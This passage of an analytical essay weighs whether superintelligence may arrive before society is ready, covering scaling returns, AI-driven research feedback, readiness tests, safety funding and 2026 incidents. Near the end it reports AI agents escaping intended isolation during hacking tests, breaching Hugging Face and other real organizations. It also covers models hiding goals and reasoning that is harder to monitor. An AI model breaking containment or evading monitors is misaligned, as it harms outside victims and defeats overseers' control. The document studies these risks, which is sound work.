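| 10^27 | 1.770 | 0.030 |

Each row uses ten times as much compute as the one before, and the improvement gets smaller each time. Halving the removable part of the error takes nearly ninety times as much compute.

The same history looks better on Epoch's index, because every tenfold increase in compute adds the same 15 points. Ord gives a parallel from chess, where programs have improved in a roughly straight line on the Elo rating scale while their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Neither description is more correct, so a dispute over whether AI progress is slowing may be a dispute about scales. On either scale, a developer that relies on compute alone has to multiply its spending to take each further step.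 If each step takes ten times as much compute and one costs $1 billion, the next two cost $10 billion and $100 billion, unless chips get cheaper or algorithms better.

Rising costs give developers a strong reason to look for cheaper methods. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable. GPT-4.5 depended on a very large pretraining run. For GPT-5, OpenAI relied more on reinforcement learning for reasoning, which at that point brought larger gains for the same compute and worked well on a smaller model. But the total effort also includes the research behind the new method, which somebody had to pay for before the cheaper training run was possible.

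Diminishing returns also affect who can build advanced systems. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that even companies whose budgets grow exponentially will eventually have little advantage over those with small fixed budgets, because everyone benefits from better algorithms and chips while the leaders' extra spending brings smaller and smaller gains. If so, the high cost of frontier training will limit the number of capable projects less than one might expect. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the shrinking advantage to the models all learning to imitate the same thing, human text, and are unsure whether it will keep shrinking when models learn by reinforcement or from data they generate themselves.

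### When AI does the research

Good ideas tend to get harder to find as a field matures. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more researchers. AI might be an exception if AI systems could do the work of the extra researchers.

AI models already do some of the work of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, which gives a figure of roughly four times. Favaro and Clark (2026) found that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. These numbers are hard to interpret, since people are poor judges of their own productivity and more code does not necessarily mean more discoveries. In tests, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours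 on optimization problems, but they solve few of the complex debugging problems.

Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback has to be for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in human researchers or compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Their calculation runs as follows:

1. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that 1% more effort eventually yields 1% more efficiency.
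2. An improvement of about 15% in efficiency raises capability by one point on Epoch's index.
3. So if one extra point of capability makes research at least 15% more productive, it leads to at least one further point, and the acceleration sustains itself.

Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports of how much AI has sped up their work to estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point of AI progress since the launch of coding agents. Each point of progress therefore leads to only about 0.6 of another. The acceleration would fade without more people and chips, but the feedback still increases how much progress a given amount of money buys. If the 9% stayed constant, one point gained by means other than this feedback would eventually grow to about two and a half. Cunningham and colleagues believe the 9% has been rising, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in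 the near future.

The 15% threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, and estimates of that conflict. For pretraining, Ho and colleagues (2024) put the growth at threefold a year, while a separate 2025 paper by Gundlach and others puts it at 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier. For the whole training process, Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimate 3.5-fold and Ho (2026) tenfold. Repeating the calculation with each figure, and changing nothing else, gives very different thresholds:

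| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research productivity needed per point |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, frontier) | 18% |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (whole process) | 13% |
| 10-fold (whole process) | 7% |

The observed 9% would already be enough on the highest estimate. However, research effort may be growing faster than the calculation assumes. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by AI for internal coding work had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort is growing faster, each unit of effort is producing less, and the threshold is higher. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that the loop is still too weak, but the data are poor, and better data could overturn that conclusion.

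Bottlenecks could stop an acceleration after it has begun. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute. If AI cut the compute for one to almost nothing but could not improve the other, the total would fall only by about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce spurts of growth. The acceleration would also fall short of superintelligence if, as they warn might happen, AI systems got much better at improving algorithms but not much better at other work.

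Ord adds a limit that most economic models ignore: the generation time, which is how long each round of AI improving AI takes. In a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI systems that do research run on the computers they improve. The first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the second takes one because the systems now work twice as fast, the third takes six months, and after four years speed becomes infinite. Speed becomes infinite only because the intervals shrink towards zero. If no round could take less than a month, there would be at most twelve rounds a year, and capability would stay finite however much each round added.

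Real generation times range from seconds for redesigning the software around a model, to months for improving pretraining, to possibly decades for replacing the machines that make advanced chips. Ord therefore thinks it plausible that AI progress would speed up as machines took over the research, settle at a much faster but steady rate of growth, and eventually level off. He also thinks measurements like the 9% are only limited evidence about whether growth will become explosive, because that depends on the whole future course of the loop. But he doesn't find this reassuring, because even if AI only made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would arrive every year, bringing many of the dangers of an explosion.

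Researchers were divided on the question even before coding agents became common. In a 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median respondent gave roughly even odds that, if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years.

### Doubts about the current path

Andrew Ng argued a decade ago that progress needs new ideas more than larger machines. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, makes a modern version of this argument. He has long said that a system trained to predict text does not acquire a working model of the physical world or the ability to plan, and that larger language models will not reach human-level intelligence. The flattening loss curve gives his view some support, since a system that imitated human text perfectly would not obviously be smarter than the people who wrote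 it.

Defenders of current methods reply that developers no longer train models only to imitate. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for whatever works, so the model can learn skills that no human text contains. This training works best where a computer can check the answer, such as whether a program runs correctly or a proof is valid. Negotiating a treaty or running a company gives no such quick and reliable score. Ord suspects that current methods might fail in fields like these even with unlimited compute. The dispute depends on whether skills learned on checkable problems carry over to such fields, and faster progress in mathematics and programming cannot settle that.

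The philosopher David Thorstad doubts the feedback loop. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), he argues that believers in an intelligence explosion assume sustained, accelerating growth without good evidence for it. His reasons for doubt are that ideas get harder to find, the slowest part of a process limits the whole, and physical resources run out. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take the dangers of superintelligence very seriously, but in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) they list Thorstad's paper among what may be the strongest arguments against an intelligence explosion.

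The standard model of research growth shows how quickly ideas must get harder to find to stop AI research from accelerating. Ord writes it as Ȧ = δL^λA^(1−β), where A is the level of technology, Ȧ is its rate of improvement, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, while β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above zero makes percentage growth slow down. But if AI systems do the research and A measures their efficiency, the number of effective researchers is compute multiplied by A. The exponent on A then becomes 1 + λ − β, and percentage growth accelerates whenever λ is greater than β. A sceptic therefore has to show that ideas get harder to find fast enough to outweigh the extra researchers, or that something else holds the process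 back.

Physical shortages are the most likely near-term constraint on progress toward superintelligence. Training needs electricity, memory chips and places to build, and all three depend on suppliers or voters whom AI companies don't control. Cunningham and colleagues think future growth in compute may run into limits on power, capital or the growth of the wider economy. Better software could make up for some of the shortfall, but developers also need compute to test it. These limits could delay superintelligence by years, but they would prevent it only if they held even as algorithms kept reducing the compute it requires.

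Even if LeCun is right, the spending should still have some effect. The money also pays for more researchers every year, some of whom work on alternatives to language models. One of them may find the missing idea, and the data centres to run it would already exist.

### What earlier programmes suggest

Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The comparison assumes that a large enough effort can achieve superintelligence. Some past programmes had goals that could be reached this way, but others did not.

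The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion between 1942 and 1945, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. The four largest AI spenders together spend about six times that in a quarter. Before the project's heaviest spending began, physicists knew why a bomb should work and could estimate how much uranium or plutonium it would need. More than 80% of the money went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, which were built to produce this material. Nobody knew which production method would succeed, so the project paid for several at once. It tested a bomb in July 1945.

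Fusion research has run since the 1950s without producing a commercial power plant. Here too the basic physics was sound, since fusion powers the sun. But researchers could not reliably hold extremely hot fuel together for long enough, and they kept meeting new difficulties as they built larger machines. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California, which cost about $3.5 billion to build, produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. Supporters of fusion say, with some justification, that governments never paid for a serious attempt. A 1976 American plan set out how much money a demonstration reactor would need, and later budgets fell far short. The history of fusion therefore shows that decades of moderate funding can fail to produce a working technology, but it doesn't show what a wartime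 budget would have achieved.

Japan's Fifth Generation project is the closest parallel in subject. The trade ministry launched it in 1982 to build computers that would reason by formal logic and understand ordinary language, and spent more than 50 billion yen (about $400 million) on it over roughly a decade. The engineers built parallel machines that ran logic programs quickly, but faster logic did not bring the intelligence they had hoped for. Meanwhile, ordinary commercial computers improved so much that the special hardware lost most of its advantage.

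Three famous cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that the size of a budget matters less than whether people know what the money has to buy. The Manhattan Project's scientists could estimate how much material they needed, and factories could make it. The Fifth Generation's engineers could count their machines' logical steps per second, but had no good reason to think that any number of steps would produce intelligence.

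AI today has features of both kinds of project. As in the Manhattan Project, developers can use a law to predict roughly what more spending will buy, and they have enough money to try several approaches at once. They also have paying customers, which fusion never had and the Fifth Generation's machines largely lacked. But the law predicts error on text, and nobody has calculated how much compute superintelligence would need or shown that any amount would be enough. The nearest equivalent to the physicists' estimate would be a reliable measurement showing that the research feedback loop is well above the threshold. Most of the data needed for that measurement is available only to the AI companies, including how much of their research budget they spend on running AI systems as researchers.

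## What being ready would consist of

People can only compare how fast superintelligence and readiness are approaching if they can tell when society is ready. Any government or company can declare itself prepared, so each part of readiness needs a test that could show it is missing. Readiness has at least five parts: alignment that people can verify, security against theft and escape, institutions able to halt a project, agreements between states, and a society able to absorb the change.

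### Tests that someone could fail

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) sets a demanding standard for alignment by requiring techniques that make a superintelligent system behave as intended without excessive cost, delay or loss of performance. The limit on lost performance matters because a developer in a hurry may skip a method that makes its system half as useful.

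Verifying alignment is a separate problem. Developers have relied on people to spot bad behaviour and penalize it, which stops working when a system does things that people can't follow. A system might also behave well during training so that it could gain power later. A useful test would therefore examine the auditors as well as the model. One team could train some models to have hidden goals and mix them with ordinary ones, and a second team would try to identify them. If the auditors missed any, nobody should rely on their approval of a real system. Even a perfect score would leave some doubt, because the test models would be weaker than a superintelligence. Researchers at Anthropic wrote on the company's alignment blog that they were unlikely to understand alignment well enough in time, and even less likely to know if they had succeeded.

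Security has to prevent both the theft of a model and its escape. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numerical values learned in training, gets the system without its owner's safeguards, and a misaligned model might try to copy itself out. To test its security, a developer could hire intruders as skilled as a foreign intelligence service to try to steal the weights, and let the model try to break out of a sealed replica of its usual environment. A national security agency could certify the result, since it knows what foreign spies can do, but it might also want the model for itself.

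*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a set of principles that conservative, progressive and civil-society groups published in 2026, describes well what an institution would need to halt a project. It states that overseers of highly autonomous systems need "genuine authority to understand, prohibit, and override". A regulator could fail on any of these if its staff did not understand the training records, the law did not let it refuse permission, or a company ignored its order. The most convincing test would be an unannounced drill in which the regulator ordered a real, profitable training run to stop and independent observers timed the shutdown.

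An agreement between states is only useful if the parties can detect cheating. They could test this by having each government hide a training run of an agreed size and seeing whether the others find it. An inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency could run the exercise and publish the results. Bostrom and his co-authors add that if a failure to coordinate would be catastrophic without drastic measures, someone has to be able to take those measures in time. They note that well-considered international rules usually take years or decades to develop.

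No drill can show whether a society could absorb the change. Bostrom and his co-authors would want political systems to keep order, adapt, and soften the disruption. One partial indicator is how fast institutions act in an emergency they already recognize. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the announcement of its trial results. The regulator has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings, which may explain part of the delay. No single body could certify that a whole society is ready, though many could measure delays like this one.

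### When the frontier passes the safety range

Carlsmith's model, in which safety research has to keep ahead of capability, shows how some of these parts fit together. Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, builds it in four steps:

1. Place every AI system on a single scale of power, which covers both what it can do and what people allow it to do.
2. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful system it has developed or deployed so far.
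3. Its safety range extends up to the most powerful system that it could develop or deploy safely.
4. The developer is safe as long as its frontier stays within its safety range.

Safety progress extends the range. Risk evaluation estimates where the frontier and the range are, and where the next system would put them. Capability restraint is the ability to slow or stop development that would go beyond the range. It can come from a law, a company's own caution, a shortage of chips, an agreement between rivals, or a boycott.

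Carlsmith compares AI development to exploring a dark cave with toxic slime on some surfaces, which releases poison gas if anyone touches it. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime safely (safety progress) and a weak flashlight for finding it (risk evaluation). They also need the discipline to stand still until the way is clear (capability restraint).

An example with invented numbers shows how a developer becomes unsafe. Suppose its frontier starts at 50 and rises by 10 points a year, while its safety range starts at 60 and rises by 5. Suppose also that its tests make its safety range look better than it is, so the developer always overestimates it by 5 points.

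| Year | Capability frontier | True safety range | Range as the developer estimates it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 60 | 65 |
| 1 | 60 | 65 | 70 |
| 2 | 70 | 70 | 75 |
| 3 | 80 | 75 | 80 |

The frontier reaches the limit of the safe range at year two, and any more powerful system built after that is unsafe. There may be no visible sign that this has happened. A developer that sincerely meant to stop at the limit would continue until year three, because its measurements would not show until then that it had reached the limit.

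If superintelligence begins at 100 on this scale, the developer could build it in year five, but not safely until year eight. The developer would have to wait three years or raise its safety progress from 5 points a year to 8.

A less advanced developer can become unsafe before the leader does. Suppose a weaker rival has a frontier of 45 and a safety range of 50, and both rise at the same speeds as the leader's. The rival becomes unsafe after one year. If the leader shared safety methods that raised the rival's range to 60, the rival would have three years. A regulator that watched only the most advanced developer would miss this danger.

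Carlsmith calls this a toy model and lists many things it leaves out. For example, capability has many dimensions, safety is a matter of degree, developers' risks interact, and a company that could build a system safely might still choose an unsafe method. The model also doesn't show where the range is, because that depends partly on how hard alignment turns out to be. Carlsmith distinguishes this difficulty, which is a fact of nature, from a civilization's competence, meaning how hard a problem it could handle. The same laboratories and laws might be good enough if trained systems rarely deceive their developers, but nowhere near enough if they usually do. Anyone who claims that society is ready should therefore state how hard they assume alignment to be.

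### Scientific consensus and public consent

The best-known public criterion for readiness is in the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risks, released in October 2025. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad agreement among scientists that "it will be done safely and controllably". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists among the signatories the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The institute counts 134,015 signatures. The institute defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. This is a lower bar than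 Bostrom's, so the prohibition would cover some systems that he would not call superintelligent.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, said that it only required adequate safety measures and was not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense. The Statement puts the burden of proof on developers, but it does not specify who would judge whether they have met it or what the threshold would be.

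The words "will be done" also make the scientific condition harder to meet. Researchers might agree that a safe method exists but doubt that a company under pressure would use it. To certify that superintelligence will be safe, they would have to judge the company's management, the law and the behaviour of rivals, and computer scientists have no special expertise in these subjects.

A survey could measure consensus against a threshold fixed in advance, such as 90% of AI researchers putting the chance of catastrophe below 1%. The field has recently been far from that. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a survey of more than 2,500 researchers in which just over half gave at least a 10% chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. A panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change could weigh the evidence instead of counting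 opinions, but it would still face conflicts of interest, because many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that sell them. A consensus could also be wrong, particularly if it rested on years of good behaviour by weaker systems.

The main evidence on public consent is a poll that the Future of Life Institute published with the Statement, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). It surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Only 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 64% said that superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it was shown to be safe and controllable.

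The 64% combines two opinions. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% said that superhuman AI should never be developed, and 34% said it should be developed only after confirmation that it was safe. (Transformer disclosed that the institute donates to its publisher.) If the 30% never changed their minds, support could not exceed 70%, so whether "strong" buy-in is possible depends on how much support counts as strong. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The poll does not show that, because the 95% includes everyone who did not endorse the status quo, whatever their reason.

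In the pollster's analysis for the Future of Life Institute (2025), a majority of respondents still expected superhuman AI to be developed, and half expected expert-level AI to come with minimal safeguards. A government would be misreading the public if it took this resignation for consent.

Later polling gave similar results. In March 2026, a web survey of 1,004 likely voters, published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, used nearly the same wording as the Statement. It found 69% in favour of the prohibition and 9% against. The exact percentages deserve some caution, because campaigners published both polls and a question about waiting for scientific consensus is easy to say yes to. Independent surveys also found concern about AI. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland surveyed 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025, and its director concluded that Americans were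 wary of government regulation but warier of unconstrained AI. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found low trust in AI and more concern than excitement.

The two superintelligence polls show that many Americans want developers to wait, but neither measured buy-in, because neither asked people to approve a particular plan for going ahead. Both also surveyed only Americans. Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would share the risk. A legislature or a referendum could give consent for a single democracy, but no institution could give it for the whole world, including her.

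### What alignment would leave unsettled

Many people who expect superintelligence think alignment decides everything: if it fails, people lose control, and if it succeeds, the aligned system solves the remaining problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, and they list "grand challenges" that would come with it besides AI takeover:

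- New weapons could spread. By their calculation, one lethal insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar.
- A small group could seize power with an automated army and then keep its values in force indefinitely by copying loyal AI systems.
- Societies would have to decide whether AI systems have rights. A rule of one vote per system would favour whichever systems copied themselves fastest.
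- A country that reached the resources of the solar system first could turn a brief technological lead into lasting dominance.
- Competition could reward the developers and states most willing to cut corners.
- Persuasive AI could spread falsehoods, or make people so suspicious that they ignored good advice.

They add challenges that nobody has thought of yet, and the task of sharing the new wealth.

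These challenges are dangerous partly because technology would accelerate more than institutions. People can't think ten times as fast, and elections and courts would still run on their usual schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. In their version, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote of the real crisis that if the administration had had to decide within 24 hours, it would have taken a course "filled with far more risks".

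The tenfold figure is an extrapolation from trends in AI, and bottlenecks like those in AI research could make it much too high. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and simulation to speed up more than fields that need slow experiments. But institutions could fall behind even if the acceleration were much less than tenfold. AI advisers, forecasters and negotiators might help them keep up, though people would still have to understand the advice and agree to act on it.

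Society doesn't have to solve all these problems in advance. On MacAskill and Moorhouse's reasoning, people can leave a problem to aligned superintelligence if three things are true:

- The problem will arise only after such a system is available to help.
- No opportunity to solve it will disappear before then.
- Early work would do little to change how soon that help comes, how good it is, or who can use it.

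Searching for new drugs without AI can mostly wait, because an AI system good at drug discovery would soon overtake the work. Efforts to prevent coups need to start early, because people could use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country, and they would then control the superintelligence that came later. Treaties also need an early start, because they take years to negotiate and superintelligence might not shorten that time.

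Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will build superintelligence first. The United States and China could agree now that whichever builds it first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one of them had built it, that country would have little reason to agree.

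This test makes the list of preparations shorter and more practical. But it doesn't justify postponing work on alignment, because the test depends on having an aligned superintelligence to help.

### Three hard cases

A society is not ready for superintelligence, even if it is well aligned, unless institutions can overrule whoever controls it. A ruler could control a system that pursues exactly the goals its developers gave it, the main one being obedience to the ruler. The system's reliability would make the situation worse, because the ruler would not need the soldiers and officials that dictators rely on today, who sometimes refuse orders. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest training AI systems to refuse to help with extreme grabs for power, even legal ones, but this would work only if someone other than the ruler decided how to train the system.

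A careful laboratory in a country with no relevant law is a less extreme case. It stays within its safety range, and its caution counts as capability restraint in Carlsmith's model. But the laboratory might abandon that caution under a new chief executive or after a bad year for revenue, and its caution doesn't bind other companies. So the laboratory may be ready in a country that isn't. A law would not necessarily fix this, because a regulator that understood less than the laboratory might require the wrong precautions.

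A country's preparations help more against some dangers than others when its neighbour is unprepared. Good unemployment insurance and officials who know how to use AI help its people whatever happens abroad. Its laws and careful companies offer little protection against a misaligned superintelligence that escapes from the neighbour's data centre. It can strengthen its defences, share safety methods and press for inspections, but it can't make itself ready alone, because the world is only as ready for loss of control as the least prepared developer able to build superintelligence.

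### Preparing for something unknown

A sceptic might object that nobody can prepare for a technology whose form is unknown. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University, described the underlying problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people could easily change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing course is slow and expensive.

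Both halves of Collingridge's dilemma apply to superintelligence. Amodei's account of the rules that legislators might have written in 2023 illustrates how little people know early on, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that many of the past century's challenges were not even close to foreseeable in 1925. Changing course later could be much harder than in Collingridge's cases. A city built around cars can still change, at great expense, but people who had lost control of a superintelligence might not be able to change anything. Waiting for full knowledge is therefore more dangerous than preparing without it, provided that early preparation is cheap or easy to reverse.

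Much of the preparation for superintelligence doesn't depend on what form it will take. A regulator that can stop a training run within hours is useful whatever the model's design, as are secure data centres and officials who can make decisions quickly. Governments can also settle in advance what would trigger stronger measures. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest treating the automation of half of machine-learning researchers' work as a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun. If the sign never appeared, preparing for it would have wasted little. They compare such preparation to home insurance, which has to be bought before a fire starts.

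The objection is more convincing when applied to alignment and its verification. A method for detecting hidden goals in today's neural networks may fail on a system built differently, and general skill at making decisions would not replace such a method. Researchers can prepare for the systems they expect, but if superintelligence takes a different form, they will have to redo at least part of the work and all of the tests.

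## Whether readiness is keeping pace

Nobody measures readiness over time, so people usually compare the money, labour and compute that go into making AI safe with what goes into making it more capable. They often put the ratio at one to a hundred. A commentary in Singapore's *Business Times*, for instance, predicts that investment in AI will reach a hundred times the cost of the Manhattan Project, and suggests that spending on safety may be a hundred times smaller. The Manhattan Project cost about $35 billion in today's money, so these figures imply about $35 billion for safety, which is far more than the known funders of safety work are giving.

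### Checking the one-to-a-hundred claim

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the fundraising platform Manifund, lists 13 funders whose figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. More than half of the 2026 money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and building the field, and projects more than $1 billion for 2026.

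These totals are rough. Some money is counted twice, because one funder gives through another. For Coefficient's 2025 giving, Manifund uses $409 million, which is everything that two of Coefficient's funds paid out. Its $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is an estimate, based partly on more than $130 million of grants that the foundation said in June it was finalizing. The foundation had not published a list of those grants by November. Some commitments also cover several years, so actual spending in 2026 will be lower than the headline figure. For example, Coefficient recommended more than $70 million over two years for the research group Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI.

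The list also leaves out most of what AI companies and governments spend on safety themselves. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimated safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July. This is limited evidence of what companies spend, because it covers one week at one company, which decided for itself what to count as safety.

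Some AI work is hard to classify as either safety or capability work. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and a better product. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities to avoid it. They think it is much worse to miss work that speeds up AI progress than to include some that doesn't, so they would count doubtful cases as capability work. Under that rule, the share of a company's work that counts as safety could be lower than the company's own estimate.

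Safety staffing is also hard to measure. For *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) asked OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI how many people they had working on safety, and they declined to answer. She then had Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Mint's reprint of her column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports an estimate of 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees. Glass.ai used a broad count that included temporary fellows and people who had taken part in schemes that pay for finding software bugs. Even so, three of the companies called the estimate too low, again without giving their own numbers. Anthropic said that its figure of 119 "materially understates" how many people work on reducing risks.

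A broader count, covering organizations that specialize in AI safety, put the field at about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. It relied on the organizations' websites and on guesses about how many of their employees work on safety, and it missed many academics and Chinese institutes. Its figure for Anthropic was 40 technical safety researchers, about a third of what Glass.ai found a few months later. A forum post, *how much of ai labs research is safety*, counts publications instead, using a language model to judge from each title whether the work is about safety. But companies have good reason to publish their safety research and keep their best training methods secret, so publications probably overstate safety's share of their research.

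The ratio depends almost entirely on what one compares:

| Comparison | Safety | Capability or other work | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety grants and the four largest spenders' capital spending, 2025 | $0.57 billion | $410 billion | 1 to 720 |
| The same, expected for 2026 | $1.85 billion | $725 billion | 1 to 390 |
| Staff at four AI companies, early 2026 | 373 | more than 10,600 | 1 to 28 |
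| Anthropic's research compute, one week in July 2026 | 6% | 94% | 1 to 16 |

A ratio of one to a hundred falls between these figures but matches none of them. The first two rows exaggerate the imbalance because they leave out the companies' own safety work and include many data centres that run ordinary software. The last two rows cover only people and computers inside leading AI companies, and leave out spending on building chips and power supplies. No single ratio covers all of this, but safety gets much less in every row.

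Growth matters more than the ratio for the argument about investment, because the odds of an unready arrival rise only if the arrival rate of superintelligence grows by a larger factor than that of readiness. On these figures, safety grants will roughly triple between 2025 and 2026, while the four companies' capital spending will rise by 77%. If each arrival rate grew in proportion to the corresponding spending, the odds of an unready arrival would fall by almost half.

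AI safety research is unlikely to grow as fast as its funding. The field's staff grew by about 40% a year between 2022 and 2025, while staff numbers at frontier AI companies have been doubling or tripling each year. Coefficient Giving says its work is limited mainly by staff time, and that there are "more promising projects than there are people to work on them". When grants triple but the number of trained people does not, some of the extra money goes into higher salaries and larger computing budgets, which help but do not triple the amount of research.

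The growth is also concentrated in a few rich countries. Independent AI safety work in China has almost no money, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, although the country has 539 billionaires and many talented graduates who want to do it. Chinese law requires charities to register, accept government supervision and work under the leadership of the Communist Party, which makes it hard to fund an independent organization. Technical safety research there is still growing, but the state has to take the lead. If a Chinese company came close to superintelligence, safety work funded by grants in San Francisco would help only to the extent that its results reached that company.

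### Progress and setbacks in the laboratories

The most encouraging technical result of 2026 was a study Anthropic reported in August, in which AI systems did the work of alignment researchers and mitigated all ten of their target failures. This is direct evidence that some alignment work no longer has to wait for scarce human researchers.

However, the study tested repairing known failures, which may be easier than finding them. Someone had to identify the ten failures before the work could begin, and such a list can't include failures that nobody has noticed. Mitigation also makes a failure rarer or less harmful, but doesn't prove that it won't recur in a more capable model. And people need to be able to tell whether a fix worked, which is easiest for failures with clear symptoms and hardest for a system that behaves well because it knows it is being watched.

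One of the main tools for monitoring models has become less dependable. Recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers or other models can check it for signs of deception. OpenAI found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced released model, was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. In Carlsmith's terms, the capability frontier moved forward while part of the safety range moved back. Monitoring may still catch a good deal of deception, but safeguards that rely on readable reasoning are now weaker.

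The year's worst setbacks happened outside the AI laboratories' own systems. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but METR's investigation reported that about 700 of some 1,200 took part. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. Both companies had further cases, including one in September in which an OpenAI agent reached an outside service from a training run.

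In the Hugging Face attack, the companies in effect ran an escape test by accident, and it harmed real victims. The most worrying part is how long OpenAI took to conclude that its own agents were probably responsible. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th. OpenAI, which could have stopped the agents, did not reach its conclusion until the 20th, a week after the attack ended.

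None of these incidents was a full loss of control, because people eventually corrected and stopped the systems. The agents were also in exercises that rewarded hacking, so the incidents are weaker evidence of how ordinary assistants behave. But they show that containment was weaker than the developers believed. OpenAI needed outside help to understand what had happened, and Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Redwood Research was one of two key organizations it brought in.

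Broader incident counts are less informative. *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards* (Wray, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which recorded 233 AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. That is a rise of 55%, but far more people used AI in 2025 and journalists were looking harder for problems, so the count could rise even if each use became safer. Wray also complains that developers report results on capability tests much more often than on responsible-AI tests. This point is more useful, because a company can't show that it is safe with tests it doesn't publish.

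Tests can also lag behind the dangers they are meant to detect. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) places dangers on a single scale of severity. It assumes that a test never shows a danger the AI model doesn't have, but may miss one it does have. The most severe danger that testers find is therefore a lower limit on the most severe one the model has. If the tests are equally sensitive along the whole scale, the chance that they reveal that a model has crossed a threshold is 1 − e^(−kd), where k is their sensitivity and d is how far past the threshold the model already is.

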